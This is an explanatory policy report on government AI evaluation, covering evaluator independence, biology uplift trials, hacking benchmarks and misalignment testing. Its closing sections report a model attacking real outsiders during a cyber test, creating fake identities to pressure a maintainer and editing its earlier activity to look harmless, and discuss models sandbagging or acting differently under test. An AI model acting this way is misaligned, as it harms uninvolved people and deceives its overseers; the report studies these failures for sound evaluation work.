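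The NSA supplied P and Q without showing how it had chosen them. In 2004 a NIST cryptographer asked where Q came from. A contractor working on the standard replied, in an email that later became public, that the NSA had rejected a more open way of choosing Q and did not want the subject discussed publicly. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, pointed out at a cryptography conference that the designer could have kept d. NIST left the generator in the standard for six more years, and the security company RSA made it the default in a toolkit for other software makers.

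In September 2013, newspapers reported, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the agency had worked to weaken encryption standards. Within days NIST advised people to stop using the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, and in 2014 it removed the generator from the draft of its revised standard. Nobody outside the NSA has proved that the agency kept d, the secret number that would let it predict the generator's output. But the design was dangerous no matter who held that number. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper Networks discovered unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers found that an intruder had replaced Juniper's value for Q, one of the generator's constants, with a different one.

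This could happen without anyone at NIST falsifying anything, and the formulas worked exactly as published. NIST's mistake was to trust the NSA, which knew more about cryptography than NIST did and also had the job of breaking other people's codes. In 2014, a panel of outside experts convened by NIST's advisory board reviewed the case and told NIST to build up its own expertise in cryptography, so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary.

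NIST still consults the NSA, as the law requires, but in 2016 it adopted a written process that commits it to public review and to openness about the NSA's contributions. It also used an open competition to choose its next major standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. Cryptographers around the world submitted designs and attacked each other's. One candidate, SIKE, survived several years of these attacks, but in 2022, before NIST had standardised it, two academics broke it with an attack that took about an hour on an ordinary processor.

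CAISSI probably needs the advice about expertise less than NIST's cryptographers did. Transformer describes CAISSI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. The bigger difference is that Shumow and Ferguson needed only the published standard to find the problem, whereas nobody outside the government can inspect the NSA's classified hacking benchmark. CAISSI's cleared staff should therefore be able to rerun it, and to publish an unclassified statement if they think the NSA has set the wrong threshold.

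### Which safeguards would have helped

A legal right to publish would have made the most difference in June. The Energy Information Administration, which produces the government's energy statistics and forecasts, has had one since 1977. It is part of the Energy Department, but its administrator does not need approval from any other federal official for the substance of its technical reports. A similar clause would have let CAISI's director lawfully ignore the instruction to pause, and Congress could add one to the AI Security and Innovation Act at almost no cost.

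The clause would not help if somebody classified the evaluation, so it would need a quick way to settle disputes about secrecy. Publishing should also be a duty, not only a right. If the law required a public summary of every completed evaluation by a fixed date, a director couldn't trade a gentler report for access to the next model, and a developer would gain little by asking for one. Some developers might then stop volunteering their models. The center could discourage this by naming those who declined, though only compulsory access would solve the problem.

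Fixed terms protect officials much less unless the law also limits dismissal. The commissioner of labor statistics has a four-year term, yet President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer from that post in August 2025, hours after a weak jobs report. Members of the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation, have six-year terms. The White House removed all of them one Friday in April 2026 and gave a reason the following Monday, according to Times Higher Education's *National Science Foundation's future in doubt after board cull* (2026).

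Governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, have stronger protection because the law lets a president remove them only for cause. When Trump tried to dismiss Governor Lisa Cook in August 2025, the Supreme Court let her stay in office until it could hear the case. Even a few months' delay like that could give an evaluator enough time to finish a report.

But in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down removal protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, who had considerable power over private companies. CAISSI's director is a more junior official who can't order a company to do anything, so the legal case for protecting that position is stronger, though still uncertain. One proposal would let the center license private auditors, which might weaken that case.

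It isn't clear that removal protection would have kept either director in the job. If Burns was still being hired, there was no term to protect. Fall resigned, and if Commerce always saw the appointment as temporary, it could have filled the post with an acting director under the new law too. Congress would have to set a deadline for naming a permanent director and bar the administration from using acting directors to get around it.

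Multi-year funding would weaken any future threat to cut CAISSI's budget, which may be worth having for a center that got about a third of this year's money from a loan. It would not have stopped anything that happened to CAISSI in 2026, since nobody is known to have cut its budget. It also isn't complete protection. Congress used to fund the Corporation for Public Broadcasting two years ahead to shield it from political pressure, but in July 2025 it took back $1.1 billion it had already approved.

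Having several clients helps an evaluator survive the loss of one. JASON, the panel that reviewed the plutonium research, lost its long-standing Pentagon contract in 2019, and NNSA kept it going. CAISSI already works with other agencies, but they all answer to the same president, so none could have protected it from a White House order. A client outside the administration can offer more protection, as when Sandia examined the Iowa explosion for Congress. A foreign partner can also help. UK AISI had its own copy of the Kimi K3 results, so Washington would have found it awkward to suppress them. This protection is limited to models the British can get, and in September the administration was asking American developers not to share unreleased ones.

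An inspector general investigates misconduct inside a department and reports to both Congress and the department's head. The Commerce Department's inspector general has investigated political pressure on scientists before. In September 2019, President Trump wrongly warned that Hurricane Dorian threatened Alabama, and government forecasters there corrected the mistake. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which is part of Commerce, then issued an unsigned statement criticising the forecasters. The inspector general traced the statement to pressure from the department's leadership, but did not publish the findings until ten months after it was issued.

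A similar inquiry would have come too late to stop the June order, but it could have established who gave the order and why Burns left, which the public still knows mainly from anonymous officials. Moving CAISSI's leaders to the White House makes such an inquiry harder, because White House offices have no inspector general. Inspectors general are also less secure in their jobs since Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. A federal judge later found that the dismissals broke the law but did not reinstate the inspectors.

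Requests from Congress achieved little in 2026. A letter from one senator, or from the senior member of a committee's minority, doesn't oblige anyone to answer. The Kimi K3 report came out three weeks after Budd's letter praising the center's work on Chinese models, but the model was only a week old by then, so the timing may be a coincidence. GAO has more power. It has a legal right to agencies' records, and the president can't dismiss its head, who serves a 15-year term. A committee could ask GAO to compare the evaluations CAISI has completed with those it has published.

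A standing reporting requirement would be better than waiting for a committee to ask. The heads of the weapons laboratories must report every year whether or not Congress asks, and CAISSI's director could have a similar duty. Whenever someone outside the center delayed or blocked an evaluation, the director would have 30 days to tell the relevant committees which model was involved, who gave the instruction and the reason given. Under this rule, the White House could still have ordered the pause in June, but the director would have had to tell Congress which official gave the order.

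## Testing for dangerous capabilities

An evaluator has to turn a general fear about a model, such as that it might help somebody make a biological weapon, into something specific enough to measure. This means describing who the attacker is, what they know, what equipment they have and which step currently stops them. If the attacker is an untrained person working alone, the evaluator needs to test whether the model can guide a beginner through the practical work, but that test would reveal little about the threat from a team of trained scientists.

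Weapons scientists at public laboratories know which steps in making a weapon are hard, including some that nobody has published, and staff with clearances can read intelligence about what real groups have tried. Developers know more about how people use their models and what the next one will probably be able to do. METR (2026) expects that testing for some of the most serious threats, such as AI helping a team of experts to design a new weapon, will require trials much harder to run than any so far, partly because expert volunteers are difficult to recruit. The national laboratories employ many such experts, so these trials may be where they can contribute most.

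### Turning a threat into a task

Evaluators cannot ask volunteers to make a real pathogen, so they pick a harmless task that needs similar skills. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) gives advice on choosing this task, based on a small trial at Los Alamos. The task should be safe even when beginners get it wrong, and it should resemble what an attacker would do. Very few people should be able to do it without the model, because a task that everyone can do leaves no room for improvement. It should have separate parts, so that someone who fails on the first day can still attempt the rest. Where possible, evaluators should judge success by an instrument reading rather than an observer's opinion.

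Finding a task that is both realistic and hard enough could take many trial runs. The Los Alamos researchers suggest starting with a realistic task and adding obstacles, such as a time limit or mislabelled samples. This is practical, but the obstacles should be ones the attacker might meet. Otherwise the trial will mostly measure skill at solving puzzles.

The national laboratories already have wet laboratories, where people handle chemicals and living cells, along with safety staff and ethics boards. Private groups can also run laboratory trials. Active Site, a private research group, ran the largest one so far, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Developers also write their own laboratory tests. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks in which AI agents interpret raw data from routine experiments. A developer can cheaply repeat such a test on every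 new model, but the test doesn't require anyone to handle a sample.

Power grids are harder for a private company to imitate. *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (Department of Energy, 2026) describes Mjölnir, a testbed that Lawrence Livermore and the Energy Department's cybersecurity office launched in April 2026. Utilities and their suppliers upload AI models that help to plan or run the grid, and the testbed attacks the models. The results show how likely a model is to behave unsafely, leak data or keep working when something fails. These tests measure how well a model withstands attacks, not whether it could carry them out.

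Stormbreaker, which followed in July, comes closer to a test of dangerous capabilities. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), Stormbreaker tests language models and AI agents in power systems and in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Testers can change one component at a time, such as the prompt, the tools or the network, and measure the effect. They can also make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. If a model can take over a simulated substation with one layer of protection but not one with three, the operator learns about the model's capabilities and also which protection is worth buying.

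Both methods address a weakness of ordinary benchmarks, which give every model the same fixed tasks and so reveal little about how a model will do with better tools. But the department announced the two testbeds without publishing a score for any named model, so they are evidence that Livermore can run this kind of test but don't yet show what frontier models can do to a power grid.

### Getting the model to do its best

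Developers usually have the advantage in elicitation, because their engineers know which settings suit the model. A public laboratory can add persistence, because it loses no sales if a long search turns up something alarming. (A model may also hide an ability on purpose, which is a problem of misalignment.)

The number of attempts matters as much as the prompts. If a model breaks into a network once in every 20 tries, an evaluator who makes a single attempt will probably record a failure. An attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Another hacking attempt takes little time or money, so the evaluator should allow many. In a wet laboratory, each attempt may take days and use up materials, so success on the first or second try is a more realistic measure.

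### The Los Alamos insulin study

Evaluators can tell how much a model helps people only by comparing their scores with those of similar people who work without it. Researchers call the difference uplift. In July 2024, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) announced a study with OpenAI, the first attempt by an American national laboratory and a developer to measure uplift at the laboratory bench. They planned to observe experts carrying out a safe laboratory task with help from GPT-4o, a model that could process images and speech as well as text.

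The researchers changed the study considerably after early volunteers found the voice and video distracting and the model repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. In the final version, ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience tried to engineer the common bacterium *E. coli* to make proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Five had the internet and used o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, through text, while the other five had only the internet. The task took three days, and anyone who failed could try again.

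| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Instrument confirmed proinsulin | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The o1 group's lead in the first row is large, but with four successes among ten people, chance alone would produce a lead at least that big about a quarter of the time. In the other rows, the gap shrinks to one person. An expert also offered help when volunteers got stuck, so the internet group's results don't show what beginners can do on their own. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge these limits, calling the work a pilot, warning that it was too small for statistically significant results, and judging that their task was too easy to reveal much uplift.

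Los Alamos designed the study, supplied the laboratory and volunteers, and paid the costs, mostly from its internal research fund. OpenAI supplied access to the models and some technical advice. This was a good division because OpenAI had no funding to withdraw. The paper came out in December 2025 and declares no other conflicts of interest. It should also have disclosed that Los Alamos had by then been running OpenAI's models on its Venado supercomputer for four months.

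The laboratory's publicity described the study less carefully than the paper did. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), which came out five months before the paper, describes nonexperts learning from AI how to "produce and purify insulin" and adds that the findings show ways AI can raise the skills of novices. The participants made proinsulin, a precursor of insulin, and did not purify it. More importantly, the article leaves out the comparison group, in which two of the five members also made proinsulin without AI.

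The paper includes every participant's result for each day, which is more than most evaluations provide. It doesn't include the conversations with the model, and it gives only impressions of the voice and video version. It also gives no verdict on whether o1 was dangerous, because the study had no threshold to compare its results with.

### Without which model?

The Los Alamos researchers compared a model with the internet, but developers increasingly compare a new model with one that people can already use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a small trial in November in which beginners wrote plans for reconstructing a virus using either an early version of Beam or Moonshot's Kimi K3. The trial didn't involve a wet laboratory, and its result was not statistically significant. Reflection's wet-laboratory trials are still at an early stage.

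Comparing Beam with Kimi K3 is a fair way to decide whether releasing Beam makes the world more dangerous, since an attacker could use Kimi K3 instead. But the baseline rises with each release. If every new model raised beginners' success by 10 per cent over the previous one, no developer would report more than 10 per cent uplift, yet success would nearly double in seven releases (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95).

A public laboratory could prevent this by keeping a control group without access to AI and comparing each model's users with it. Developers have little reason to pay for such a group, because it benefits their rivals as much as themselves. These groups are also getting harder to set up because search engines now show AI summaries. Active Site had to block AI tools with firewalls, and 4 of the 76 people in its internet group still reported occasionally using them to help them study.

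### Fixing the threshold

Before testing a model, the evaluator should know what result would be cause for concern. If this threshold is set afterward, anyone who dislikes the result can argue about where it should have been. The choice of threshold depends on how much extra risk the public should accept, so a laboratory's sponsor or Congress should make it, and the testers should explain what each option would mean in practice. Developers set thresholds for their own models and can change them.

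Forecasts can help connect a trial's result to actual danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports forecasters' prediction that the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high if a future repeat of Active Site's trial found that models made beginners five times as likely to succeed. This is a judgement, and few people have experience of predicting such outbreaks, but it gives officials a starting point. If 5 per cent of beginners succeed unaided, the fivefold threshold is a 25 per cent success rate with a model's help.

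### How many people a trial needs

Chance can produce a difference between two groups, so the evaluator has to recruit enough people to tell a real effect from luck. Let p₁ be the success rate without the model, p₂ the rate with it, and p̄ the average of the two. Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent risk of seeing an effect that isn't there and want 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. Each group then needs about

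n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

For a rise from 20 to 40 per cent, p̄ is 0.3 and the two terms in the square brackets are 1.27 and 0.53. The square of their sum is about 3.25, and dividing by 0.2² gives just over 81, so each group needs 82 people. With five in each group, as at Los Alamos, a standard exact test would detect the same rise only about 3 times in 100. A small demonstration therefore can't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, whatever the result.

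The number of people a trial needs depends heavily on the size of the effect. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 5 to 25 per cent takes only 49 people in each group, but detecting a rise from 5 to 10 per cent takes about 435. If an official asks a laboratory to rule out a doubling of a low success rate, the laboratory will need a very large trial.

Romero-Severson and colleagues reject this whole approach. They argue that people differ too much in talent and motivation, and that researchers learn more from watching closely how each person uses the model. Their own study partly supports this. The imaginary red buttons suggest that instructions for operating equipment are a weak point, and a developer might make its model refuse to give them. Ten people and a good observer may be enough for designing safeguards, but restricting a model is a yes-or-no decision that requires a numerical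 estimate. Even their own rule of thumb leads to a large trial. It sets the group size at about one divided by the chance that the attacker gives up after a failure, which means about 100 people for a determined attacker who gives up 1 per cent of the time.

### A trial with 153 beginners

Active Site ran a trial of about the right size in the summer of 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them had the internet, and about half also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Nobody taught the participants how to use the equipment or which materials to choose.

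An independent statistician assigned people to groups using NIST's public source of random numbers, so outsiders can check that nobody rigged the draw. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group they came from. The team registered its plan before the trial began and its method of analysis before learning who was in which group. These safeguards matter because one of the two funders was the developers' own Frontier Model Forum, which would welcome a reassuring result. Each funder had a representative on the advisory board and could comment on the design, but neither had authority over it.

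Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6 per cent). The team had chosen the trial's size expecting completion rates of about 40 per cent with models and 19 per cent without them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial therefore can't rule out that models help. The 95 per cent range for the ratio of the two success rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut success to about a quarter or more than doubled it. The range does exclude the forecast fivefold uplift, at least for these beginners and models. There were also signs of modest help. About 69 per cent of people with models grew human cells successfully, against 55 per cent without, and a larger share of the group with models completed 21 of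 the 22 steps that the team tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial and estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range that still included no effect.

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills that people can't pick up from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) read the transcripts with colleagues from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, and found another cause, which they describe in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Part of one task was choosing which pieces of DNA to join, a puzzle that people could solve on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with access to models as having solved it, but many of them had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used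 both the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of those (41 per cent) completed the task.

Some participants failed because the models misled them, and better models could fix that even if participants' manual skills don't improve. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes. The newer models also handle badly written questions better, which could matter a great deal for beginners, 40 per cent of whom never uploaded a picture of their work.

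A trial without laboratory work, published in the same month as Hong and colleagues' study, had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners biology problems to solve on a computer, and those with models sometimes did better than experts. Beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The two results are compatible because models in 2025 were already very good at the thinking part of the work but much less useful for the rest. An evaluator who ran only one of these trials would have badly overestimated or underestimated the danger.

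Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took a team of four more than a year. Developers launched four frontier models while it was running. METR, one of whose researchers helped to lead the trial, proposes a new trial every six months, with quick benchmarks for each model in between. At the same price, two trials a year would take 38 per cent of CAISSI's $10 million budget. METR thinks that people who can organise such trials are scarcer than money. A public laboratory may therefore do better to pay a private team to run them, while it defines the threat, supplies the control group and checks the results. METR's schedule also relies on developers being able to tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result, which they can't do once they have published its weights.

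### Published scores for hacking

Hacking is easier to test than biology because the model can do all the work itself, on a test network where it can't harm anyone. Governments have also published the most about hacking tests. In its first evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks covering hacking and other subjects. CAISI had built some of the benchmarks privately with universities and other federal agencies, a range of expertise that few private evaluators could draw on.

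CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring of 2026 was better designed than most. According to NIST, CAISI committed to a set of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made the model look bad. DeepSeek had reported that V4 was competitive with leading American models, but CAISI found that it did worse on some benchmarks, including private ones, that DeepSeek hadn't used. One of these was a set of 285 hacking puzzles, in which a model has to break into a program to find hidden text. V4 Pro scored 32 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 46 per cent, according to Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026).

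If the two scores came from independent samples of 285 puzzles, the 14-point gap would have an uncertainty of about 8 points either way. The real uncertainty for V4 Pro is larger, because CAISI tested it on only some of the puzzles and estimated its results on the rest. So Opus 4.6 was probably better at hacking, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

Critics on the forum Hacker News called the evaluation a hit piece and objected to the choice of private benchmarks. The advance commitment addresses part of that complaint, but the chosen benchmarks could still have favoured American models from the start, and outsiders can't inspect the private ones. Publishing a few retired questions from each private benchmark would help.

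Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall in CAISI and UK AISI's joint test in July, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading American models. One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives a model a known flaw in a program and measures whether it can build a working attack. UK AISI and CAISI published those scores with 95 per cent confidence intervals but didn't name the American models, so readers can't tell which of them are more dangerous.

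The British institute's latest results, from December 2026, show that this comfort did not last long. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) covers three new cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks) with stronger defences than earlier ones. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes one that imitates a small company with antivirus software on every machine. The institute gave Kimi and Mythos 5 the same hacking tools and no internet access. It switched off Mythos 5's safeguards and tested Kimi as Moonshot had released it.

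The two models performed about equally well on all three ranges, and neither completed the hardest. A successful attack cost about $42. Kimi refused no requests, so removing its safeguards would probably have made little difference. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and now has stronger models. But Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so anyone can run it, and no government or company can withdraw it. The new networks differ from those in the July test, so we can't measure exactly how much Kimi improved by comparing the scores.

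### DualChem, a test from a contractor

CAISSI develops some of its tests with outside help. In February 2025, under its original name, it signed a CRADA, a joint research contract, with Scale AI. The first product was DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for legitimate research or for harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose the subject. Government experts advised on the scope and categories, and Scale's chemists wrote and checked the questions.

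*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports results for more than 30 models. On average, they answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 per cent. The models often identified a question as potentially dangerous and then answered it anyway. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32 per cent alone and 48 per cent with a model's help.

The 16-point rise is a real improvement, but the participants were not beginners, and they answered questions instead of making anything. The gap between benchmarks and laboratory work in biology is a good reason not to read the figure as a measure of weapons risk. Surprisingly, participants with help did no better than the average model did alone, perhaps because they used a weak model or overruled correct answers. Either way, the figure may understate what someone who copied the best model's answers would gain.

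Hiring a specialist makes sense for a center with so little money, and Scale could find chemists and write questions much faster than the civil service could. But Scale also sells data and testing services to private companies, and Meta, which trains its own frontier models, bought 49 per cent of Scale in June 2025, four months after the agreement with the government. A developer that owns part of the company that writes a secret test might gain access to it, or rivals might suspect that it had, which would do nearly as much harm.

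Scale wants to do much more of this. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company could repeat the exercise in any field the government cares about, while the government would analyse the results and make policy. That division of work leaves out deciding what counts as a correct answer, the step where bias is hardest to see. CAISSI should have its own chemists mark a random sample of the answers and replace some of the questions with ones Scale has never seen. The national laboratories could provide those chemists.

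### How good tests go bad

Leaked questions can inflate a score. Suppose a model can answer 40 per cent of questions it has not seen, but 30 per cent of the test questions have leaked into its training data and it gets all of those right. Its score will be 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40, or 58 per cent. Fenkell stressed that DualChem's questions are new to the models and stay private. But Scale has already put them to more than 30 models, and if it used the developers' servers, those companies have received every question.

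Even a secret test stops being useful once it is what researchers call saturated, meaning that models get nearly everything right. If one model scores 97 per cent and the next 98, the evaluator can't tell whether the new one is slightly or vastly more capable. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used statistical methods from school exams to work out which questions still separate strong models from weaker ones, and found that many no longer do. The recent gains were mostly on hard questions that may matter for real attacks, so an average over the whole test would hide the most worrying progress. Public laboratories are well placed to write harder questions, because their specialists know things that aren't in the training data.

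Saturation also weakens the argument that evaluators should rely on benchmarks because they are cheap. According to METR, a good biology benchmark has cost roughly $0.4 million to $2.9 million to build, which is not far from the price of Active Site's trial. Models then overtake experts on most benchmarks within months.

Other results go out of date even though the test remains sound. Active Site measured mid-2025 models fairly, but its 5.2 per cent figure does not measure the risk today, because it reflects mistakes that newer models no longer make. An old model can also become more dangerous when somebody builds better software around it. In July, UK AISI estimated that the best freely downloadable models were four to seven months behind the closed ones at hacking, so a finding that only closed models have a particular ability may hold for about half a year.

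An evaluator should therefore put an expiry date on each finding and list what could make it out of date sooner, such as a new model, better tools or a leak of the questions. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest a way to keep the results of slow trials useful for longer. A large trial would show where models help or mislead people, and researchers would turn those moments into short tests to run on every new model. The DNA puzzle in Active Site's trial is a good candidate, since participants' notebooks record who got it wrong and their transcripts show what the models told them. The next large trial would then check whether the short tests had predicted its results.

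## Testing for misalignment

Finding out whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance is "a significantly harder scientific problem" than measuring what it can do, according to UK AISI. Evaluators haven't agreed on what to measure. They could count lies, sabotaged work, ignored instructions or harm to strangers, and the same model might do well on one measure and badly on another.

Evaluators who study the same behaviour can get very different results. In 2026, Anthropic and UK AISI each built simulated hacking exercises in which a model could attack outsiders who had nothing to do with its task. Anthropic found that its Mythos 5 model took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, against about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that the rates in UK AISI's exercises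 were 60 per cent for Mythos 5, 1 per cent for Opus 5 and 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 had the highest rate in both sets of exercises, so it probably is the worst of the three. But Opus 5 would seem fairly dangerous to someone who saw only Anthropic's results, and nearly safe to someone who saw only UK AISI's.

Bad behaviour may also be rare. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of its tasks, an evaluator needs about 3/p runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. For a model that sabotages one task in 100,000, that means about 300,000 runs, which at an illustrative $10 each would cost $3 million, or nearly a third of CAISSI's yearly budget. At that rate, a company whose AI agents carried out a million tasks a day would have about ten cases of sabotage daily.

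The skills for this work are mostly found at developers and a few institutes, and even UK AISI relies on a developer's program for its simulator, a version of Petri, the auditing program that came from Anthropic. In the experiments above, Anthropic's Opus 5 ran the simulations and graded the transcripts, although it was one of the models under test. Using a strong model this way is practical, but if Opus 5 tends to accept the same excuses as its sibling models, it will grade them too leniently. Järviniemi and colleagues don't discuss this among their study's limitations. A public laboratory could check for it with little effort by having people, or another developer's model, regrade a sample.

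### Volkswagen and the emissions test

Car regulators have dealt with products that detected when they were being tested. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) judged exhaust emissions mainly by running cars on rollers in a laboratory, through a published sequence of speeds. In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University attached portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, but both passed on the rollers at the California regulator's laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so the instruments were probably not at fault.

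The engineers published these results in 2014 without accusing Volkswagen of cheating. The company blamed technical problems and recalled the cars, but California's regulator tested them again and still found high emissions. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had programmed the cars to recognise the test. The software checked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the air pressure and the time since the engine started, and it fully applied the emissions controls only when these matched a laboratory test. The EPA's first public notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, which the agency found could emit up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen put the worldwide total at about 11 million.

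A week after that notice, the EPA warned manufacturers that it might test any car under any conditions a driver could reasonably expect to meet, but it didn't tell them what the extra tests would be. This wider testing found undisclosed emissions software in Fiat Chrysler diesels, and in January 2017 the EPA accused the company of failing to disclose the software in about 104,000 vehicles. Fiat Chrysler denied cheating and later settled.

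An AI evaluator can vary its tests without warning and check how the product behaves in ordinary use, as emissions regulators did after the Volkswagen scandal. But Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed the cars to cheat, so investigators could look for the code and prosecute the people responsible. A model could learn in training to behave differently under test without its developer knowing, and there would be no line of code to find. Emissions are also easier to measure than misalignment, because nitrogen oxides are measured in grams per mile and the law sets a limit.

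### What UK AISI has done

UK AISI's record is the best evidence that a public body can test for misalignment. In November 2025 it published results from simulated scenarios with three Anthropic models, one not yet released. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed case of sabotage in four models, but frequent refusals to do the work. When a model refuses a task, testers can't see whether it would have done the task honestly.

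In April 2026 UK AISI added a test in which testers give a model a record where its earlier reasoning and actions have already begun to sabotage safety research, then watch whether it continues. This way, they don't have to wait for a rare behaviour to begin by chance. A high score would show that a model continues sabotage already under way, but would reveal little about how often it would begin sabotage on its own.

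The institute has also published unwelcome findings about developers it depends on for access. In September 2026, UK AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. That same month, reports emerged that the institute would not get to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's new models.

### The July 2026 incident

UK AISI's most informative result came from a test that went wrong. In July 2026, it was comparing two cyber ranges using 122 runs across seven models. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of the runs, an AI agent had acted against real people or organisations on the open internet, with 19 such actions in total. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

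In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created several fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21 per cent. The company called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. It used deception as one way of trying to solve the exercise. UK AISI (2026) counts respect for limits as part of alignment, so a model can be misaligned even while pursuing the task it was given.

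The 21 per cent figure is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

### Replaying the attack

In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, most of the fault would lie with the test. Järviniemi and colleagues investigated by replaying the incident with different information.

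An AI agent can process only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task it periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The model continued from this edited summary for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access generated the replies to its actions.

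After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when the researchers asked it separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 runs out of 25. An explicit ban therefore had a large effect where evidence of harm had none, though a ban that fails 12 per cent of the time is not much protection. (Operators would normally put such a ban in the main instructions, where it might work better.)

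Five of the other six models in the main comparison, all except Opus 5.5, also often continued the attack in situations where they said it would harm a real person. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between answers and actions. Still, an evaluator who relied on interviews would have badly misjudged several of these models.

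Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90 per cent of its answers on this point, it cited a file in the maintainer's project that contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. In 12 per cent, it cited the date, 2026, which was correct. All the bad arguments the researchers catalogued supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these arguments, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the pattern. Järviniemi and colleagues call it motivated reasoning and suspect training rewarded the model for finishing tasks, but they didn't have the training records to check.

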